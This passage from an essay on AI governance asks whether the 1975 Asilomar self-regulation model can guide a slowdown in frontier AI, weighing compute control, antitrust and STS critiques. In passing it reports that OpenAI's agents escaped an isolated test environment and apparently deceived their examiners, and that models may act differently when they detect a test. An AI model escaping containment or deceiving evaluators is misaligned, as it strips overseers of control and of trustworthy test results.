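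Critics doubted the companies' motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, which is a reason to have somebody else set the terms but doesn't reduce the danger.

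The 1975 comparison soon reappeared. In a letter to Newsday dated 5 October, *Convene before AI runs amok* (2026), Michael Hadjiargyrou asked AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting like Asilomar and to model their safety guidelines on its principles. He noted that the biologists had dealt mostly with potential risks, whereas he considered the threat from AI real. Later that month, Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the US public broadcaster NPR, whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example when nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

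| Proposal | Pause | Meeting | Who would write the rules | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, March 2023 | At least six months for systems above GPT-4 | Not requested | Laboratories and outside experts | Outside auditors and new regulators |
| Quartz, 2023 | Not requested | Not specified | The AI industry | Not specified |
| Chehadé, April 2024 | Not requested | Up to two dozen independent scientists | The scientists | Companies voluntarily, then governments if necessary |
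| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Slower progress but no halt | Coordination between companies, then governments | Companies, then legislators | Embedded evaluators and the law |
| Hadjiargyrou, October 2026 | Not requested | AI companies and scientists | AI companies and scientists | Not specified |

Nobody in the table asked for both a pause and a meeting of scientists. If AI researchers met without a pause in training, they would have as little reason to accept strict rules as those who met in 2017.

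### Whether the model could work for AI companies

The leading AI companies are funded by investment and sales, so no public agency has the leverage over them that NIH had over its grant-holders. Rogers pointed out that the NIH rules also influenced the biotechnology industry indirectly, because the industry relied on publicly funded science for new ideas. That influence required a large public research programme at the centre of the field.

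The best substitute is probably control over computing power. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that algorithms and data are easy to copy, but that the large computing resources advanced AI needs provide "a natural enforcement point". A few companies hold most of the computing power for training the strongest models, so a regulator would not have to watch every researcher. A government could, for example, require a licence for training runs above a certain size and order data centres to refuse customers without one. This could be more effective than NIH's control over grants, because it would work on companies spending their own money. But NIH already controlled its grants when it issued the guidelines, whereas governments would need new laws to control computing power this way. Such control also works best before a model exists, since running a stolen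 copy takes far less computing power than training the original.

Competition is a harder problem. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, the other may take its customers and investors, so each keeps going unless it is confident that its rival will slow down too. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma or, with more participants, a collective action problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the second term in an interview, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). The biologists were rivals too, but mainly for discoveries, and they gave up only some of their experiments for about seven months.

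The September statements are the most encouraging evidence that companies could escape this trap. Each leader now knows that the others at least claim to want the same thing, and the embedded evaluators could tell them whether everyone was keeping to a deal. Companies also sometimes act without waiting for their rivals. Berkowitz reported that in August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But one delayed model is far from an industry-wide agreement, and Berkowitz also noted that Anthropic had wavered over whether slowing down alone was worthwhile.

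An agreement might also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids deals between rivals that restrict what they offer customers, and a promise to improve products more slowly could count as one. The biologists who agreed to postpone experiments did not have this worry. Amodei wants the government to help with this, but in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They preferred structured safety talks between the companies until Washington takes the lead. A meeting modelled on the one in 1975 would therefore probably need to involve a government from the start, at least if it discussed speed as well as safety methods.

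A commenter in Kumar's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that an AI pause would also need the agreement of many researchers around the world, whereas the molecular biologists of 1975 were a small community, mostly in the United States. The commenter adds that the biologists' pause did not stop the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme from splicing DNA, and that a useful AI pause would have to last much longer, probably with no fixed end.

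The size of the field matters less than it first appears, because most AI researchers could not train a frontier model and FLI's letter would not have affected their work. The Soviet example is more troubling. The 1975 rules were there to prevent accidents in the laboratories that followed them, so a secret Soviet programme did not undermine them as a safety measure for American laboratories. A slowdown in AI is supposed to delay a capability that could do harm wherever someone builds it, so one large programme outside the agreement could defeat much of the purpose. The Stanford panel saw competition between the United States and China as one of the main obstacles to a simple pause.

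Even a meeting that everyone attended would have to decide what the rules should require. The biologists could match containment to risk because they knew roughly how a microbe might escape and what it needed to survive. The nearest AI equivalent of physical containment is an isolated test environment, and OpenAI's agents got out of one. The equivalent of a weakened bacterium would be a model that could do no serious harm even if it escaped. Biologists could test a weakened strain by measuring how well it survived, but testing a model is less reliable because it may behave differently when it detects a test. Rob Reich, a political scientist on the Stanford panel, was more worried by the agents' apparent deception than by their coordination, and noted that there was no mature science for explaining how such models behave.

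Amodei answers that researchers could develop that science if they had more time. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The biologists wrote their rules before the safer bacteria were ready, and required stronger physical barriers in the meantime. AI researchers could likewise keep their most capable systems in stricter isolation until they had better safety tests, but they would first have to agree on how strict that isolation must be.

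## Objections from historians and scholars of science and society

Some scholars doubt that AI researchers should decide how strictly to isolate a dangerous system, even if the researchers could agree. Many of these critics work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard built the main argument from the history of biotechnology, and other scholars have since applied it to AI.

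### Hurlbut's argument

In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in Science for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, Hurlbut (2025) argued that the meeting's real legacy was an idea rather than a set of rules: that scientists can win the public's trust by governing themselves. He thinks this may secure scientists' autonomy for a time but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

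Hurlbut had set out the steps ten years earlier with Jasanoff and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which opposed using Asilomar as a model for gene editing. Scientists first narrow a broad question to the risks they know best. In 1975 they reduced the question of what genetic engineering might do to society to whether a microbe might escape from a laboratory. Biologists are the obvious people to answer that, so everyone else has to defer to them. When members of the public raise other concerns, experts tend to assume that these people have misunderstood the science. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut cite studies of technical controversies in which the public mostly disagreed with experts about how to live with a technology, not about the facts.

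The scientists gain freedom from outside control, and research goes ahead. But the neglected questions come back once products are on sale, when the public can only react to decisions others have made. Blue and Hogan, summarising Hurlbut's other work from 2015, put the objection in terms of democracy, saying that a society should shape technology according to a shared view of the public good and not leave this to the people who stand to profit.

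Part of this argument is about who has the right to decide, which evidence alone cannot settle. The claim that self-regulation leads to distrust is a historical one, and events after 1975 provide evidence both for and against it.

### Subjects missing from the 1975 agenda

The 1975 agenda omitted biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans. The participants also did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. According to Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut, the participants barely touched on ecology and did not discuss patents, industrial production or the effects on farmers and food supplies.

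Two of the omissions look worse in hindsight. Most participants thought a recent treaty had dealt with biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme. Cobb (2025), who has written a history of genetic engineering, says in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. He adds that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that two Californian universities had secretly moved to patent a key technique. If this had come out, Cobb argues, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

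Senator Edward Kennedy said at the time that the scientists' efforts were commendable but inadequate, because the issues went far beyond their technical competence, according to Stilgoe (2023), a scholar of science and technology studies at University College London. Kennedy said the scientists "were making public policy" and "were making it in private".

The second half of that complaint was a little unfair. Journalists attended, though under an embargo, and NIH later held a public hearing. But by then the scientists had settled on levels of containment as the basic approach. The public could argue about how strict the levels should be, but it was late to ask whether laboratory accidents were the right thing to worry about.

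The critics cite the fight over genetically modified crops as their main evidence of later distrust. US regulators approved the crops with little public discussion, and activists had to sue to force environmental reviews that the law already required. In other countries, protesters destroyed trial plots, consumers organised boycotts, and governments restricted American imports. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut see this as citizens reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded.

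The gap in the agenda probably explains only part of the distrust. Medicines made with recombinant DNA followed the same meeting and, as the three authors acknowledge, were accepted much more readily than the crops. Opposition to the crops was also strongest outside the United States, although scientists from several countries had helped write the 1975 rules. Differences between the products, and between the governments that approved them, seem at least as important as what the biologists discussed at the four-day meeting.

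### Jasanoff's case and the global observatory

Jasanoff wants to change what such meetings discuss as well as who attends. Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her co-authors object that this standard gives scientists a right to proceed unless someone can identify a physical danger. They think a society should also ask who will benefit. Recombinant insulin, for example, was still too expensive for some Americans 35 years after its development.

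These scholars also want people to be able to refuse a technology altogether. Germany's national Ethics Council treated a ban as a serious option in 2011, when 11 members recommended forbidding the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Parliament sided with the other 13 members and allowed the testing under strict conditions.

In 2018 Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a permanent alternative to one-off meetings, a "global observatory" for gene editing. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* quotes their description of an international network of scholars and organisations, similar to those for human rights and climate change. Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues (2018), in *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory*, gave it three tasks:

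- to collect ethical and policy responses to gene editing from around the world;
- to analyse where they agree, where they conflict and how the ideas are developing;
- to hold regular discussions, especially on neglected questions and with people whom existing forums rarely hear.

The observatory's participants would come from many cultures, institutions and disciplines, with significant representation from the global South. In a companion paper, Hurlbut, Jasanoff and colleagues (2018) wrote that science's views would be of key importance but would not take precedence over those of religion, philosophy, law or culture. The observatory would not give policy advice or try to write universal principles. Its founders accepted that a consensus might mean pausing some research until people had debated it properly. This comes close to a moratorium, but scientists would not be the only people deciding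 its purpose.

The observatory now exists. It held its first online meetings in September 2020 and received a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, according to Jasanoff's *Ethics First*. In 2025 its organisers held a summit and called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* lists the charter's first principle as beginning with questions of dignity and the common good.

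Broad participation is hard even for people who make it their main goal. The 2018 papers had 27 authors, only one of whom worked outside North America and Europe, at a university in South Korea. The observatory also cannot make or enforce rules. It might improve the questions that governments ask about a technology, but it could not replace a body like NIH.

### What Hurlbut and Jasanoff have said about AI

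Nearly all of this concerns biotechnology. Hurlbut does not seem to have written about AI directly, although the charter he and his colleagues want would cover emerging technologies in general. *Biomodifying the ‘natural’* proposes a platform similar to the observatory but with a wider scope, including AI.

In the Harvard Gazette podcast *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), Jasanoff was struck by how vague the talk of extinction was compared with the detailed promises of benefits. She asked whether people imagined AI taking control of nuclear arsenals, or weakening humans' ability to think. Her complaint has lost some force since 2026, when Amodei gave a fairly specific warning about AI agents.

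Her other points have held up better. She said that societies invest far more in accelerators than in brakes, and gave the example of nuclear waste, which the United States took seriously only after disasters at its weapons plants. She was also sceptical of ethics as an add-on to research. At a discussion of nanotechnology years earlier, someone had asked for a case in which bioethicists had told researchers to stop, and nobody could name one. The same criticism could be made of the 2017 AI principles, since no laboratory is known to have stopped a project because of them.

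Critics faulted the biologists of 1975 for considering only specific technical dangers, whereas Jasanoff faults the warnings about AI for not being specific enough. The two complaints are compatible if both reflect a worry that a small group chooses which dangers everyone else will discuss. That could happen even if governments write the rules. Amodei asked for legislation in 2026, but a law built around a company's list of dangers might still neglect what matters most to other people.

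### Three charges against the 2017 principles

Blue and Hogan make the most detailed case that FLI repeated the biologists' mistakes. They accuse it of using the Asilomar name to promote longtermism, shutting out the public, and strengthening the AI industry's control over its own rules.

Blue and Hogan argue that longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority, diverts attention from harm that AI already does, such as surveillance and racial discrimination. Their account of longtermism's origins is unreliable because they credit effective altruism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describe it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good. The movement grew out of groups that included the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and its central idea is to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

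Neither that error nor their inflated figure for attendance in 2017 affects the charge. The text of the principles is a bigger problem for it, because only five of the 23 concern longer-term issues. The charge fits FLI's 2023 letter better, since FLI asked there whether people should build minds that might one day replace them. But loss of control is no longer only a concern about the distant future, since Amodei was warning about the coming year.

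The objection that the public was excluded is stronger, because nobody outside FLI's guest list could shape the agenda. Blue and Hogan name several prominent critics of AI who were absent, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. They also name the Distributed AI Research Institute, which could not have attended because Gebru only founded it in 2021, and they overlook the representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union who did attend. Those two organisations gave the conference more breadth than the biologists' meeting had in 1975, but they attended as guests, and the organisers had drafted the principles before the meeting.

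Blue and Hogan can cite Berg himself to support their objection about industry control. He wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Companies dominated AI well before 2023, so Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, would apparently have expected the model to fail for AI. However, the secret patent makes the contrast with 1975 less sharp. FLI's letter also asked for new regulators and legal liability, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to enhance the industry's control.

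### Who else should be heard

Stilgoe thought the 2017 meeting was more inclusive than its predecessor but still produced "weak and speculative principles". Writing before Britain's AI summit in 2023, he credited people like Geoffrey Hinton with ringing alarm bells, but said that alarm bells are no guide to what to do next. He wanted to hear from people who would use AI and those whose livelihoods it would disrupt.

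He also dismissed science-fiction scenarios as a distraction from present harms. That dismissal is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but his case for consulting the public does not depend on it. People who may lose their jobs to AI have a stake in how quickly companies develop it, whether or not it might also escape human control.

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser drew on three earlier technologies and concluded that self-policing by experts has never been enough, for different reasons each time.

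The attempt at restraint over nuclear weapons partly backfired. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and some journals later agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the silence, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government to act. After the war, officials used secrecy rules against scientists who criticised policy, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb anyway. An AI company that stopped publishing for safety reasons could send its rivals a similar signal.

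These critics consider the regulation of recombinant DNA a success, but they give much of the credit to people outside science. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their planned experiments to non-specialists and debated rival safety proposals. The city then went beyond the federal rules by requiring its own biohazards committee and regular inspections. Public scrutiny did not drive the research away, and Cambridge became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology.

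The polygraph may be the closest match for AI as people already use it. American judges mostly kept polygraph results out of court, with support from scientists who doubted the device. Employers used it anyway, and a 1983 government report estimated that they gave more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same path. US police forces buy it without any regulation, and it has led to wrongful arrests of Black men. A meeting of AI researchers might agree on what laboratories should build, but it would have little influence over how employers and police forces use systems already on sale.

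### Berg's defence of a narrow agenda

Blue and Hogan report Berg's view that the meeting succeeded because it concentrated only on plausible risks that technical experts could feasibly address. The events of 1975 give this view some support. The participants nearly failed to agree about microbes alone, and agreement would have been even less likely if they had also been arguing about patents, weapons and human embryos.

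The solution also required specialists. A panel of citizens could have demanded better protection but could not have invented Brenner's biological containment. AI likewise needs specialists to work out how to test whether a model is deceiving its examiners.

The good safety record of recombinant DNA research supports Berg less strongly, because a broader meeting with different rules might well have led to the same record.

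Experts are needed, but they need not have the last word. In Cambridge, specialists wrote the technical standards, and residents then decided whether these were good enough and what to add. This seems a better division of labour than a closed meeting of scientists or an open debate about everything. It would be harder to arrange for AI, because AI companies keep many details of their models secret, whereas Cambridge residents could question scientists who were willing to describe their experiments.

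### Broader meetings in 2000 and 2025

Some of the biologists later agreed with part of the criticism. In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the original meeting, organised a return to Asilomar for scientists, philosophers, historians, legal scholars and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the participants, including many of the 1975 organisers, agreed that the old model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment did not satisfy the public. Commercial interests had also made it hard to trust scientists to regulate themselves. The participants wanted future meetings to include a wider range of values and expertise.

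About 300 people from six continents attended the "Spirit of Asilomar" summit in February 2025. A fifth were younger researchers, and the attendees also included social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising, told them that people remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists these as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist exercise that excluded others.

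The participants discussed five themes, from biological weapons to AI, and did not try to agree on a single statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released* describes three months of drafting that produced 27 texts called "entreaties". Each needed the support of only 10% of attendees, about 30 people, whereas FLI had required 90% in 2017. The low threshold let people publish specific and sometimes radical proposals, but it also meant nobody could present an entreaty as the view of the whole meeting.

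Inviting a wider range of people did not guarantee a broader discussion either. Cobb, who attended, noted that participants did not debate altering human embryos and hardly debated experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had specifically raised the second topic. He still thought the entreaties were a useful start.

Kosmehl's *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025) was much harsher. Kosmehl, a campaigner with Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders". She found that most participants worked in biotechnology, and that those from the global South had no part in organising the working groups. People worried constantly about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, but she heard nobody ask why the public had lost it. One group was designing safety levels for releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and by the last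 day participants were suggesting a new name for the scheme because "safety" did not reflect the benefits. Kosmehl came as an opponent of the industry, but her account closely matches Hurlbut's prediction that scientists would treat distrust as a public relations problem.

Making Science Public's blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the statements that the two meetings produced. In 1975, biologists made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into official rules. The 2025 meeting produced an entreaty, which asks others to act and so gives a regulator no commitment to build on. This comparison makes the 1975 statement sound firmer than it was, since it only urged scientists to follow its proposals. But the 1975 statement did set out specific precautions, and an NIH committee was waiting to adopt them. The post also argues that the public was still mainly an audience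 in 2025.

No such committee backed the summit's work on AI. One working group discussed Evo 2, an AI model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its genetic training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the virus data back and posted the altered model online. The entreaty on AI proposed "data access levels", which developers are not required to adopt. The levels would place tighter restrictions on riskier models and are modelled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 conference.
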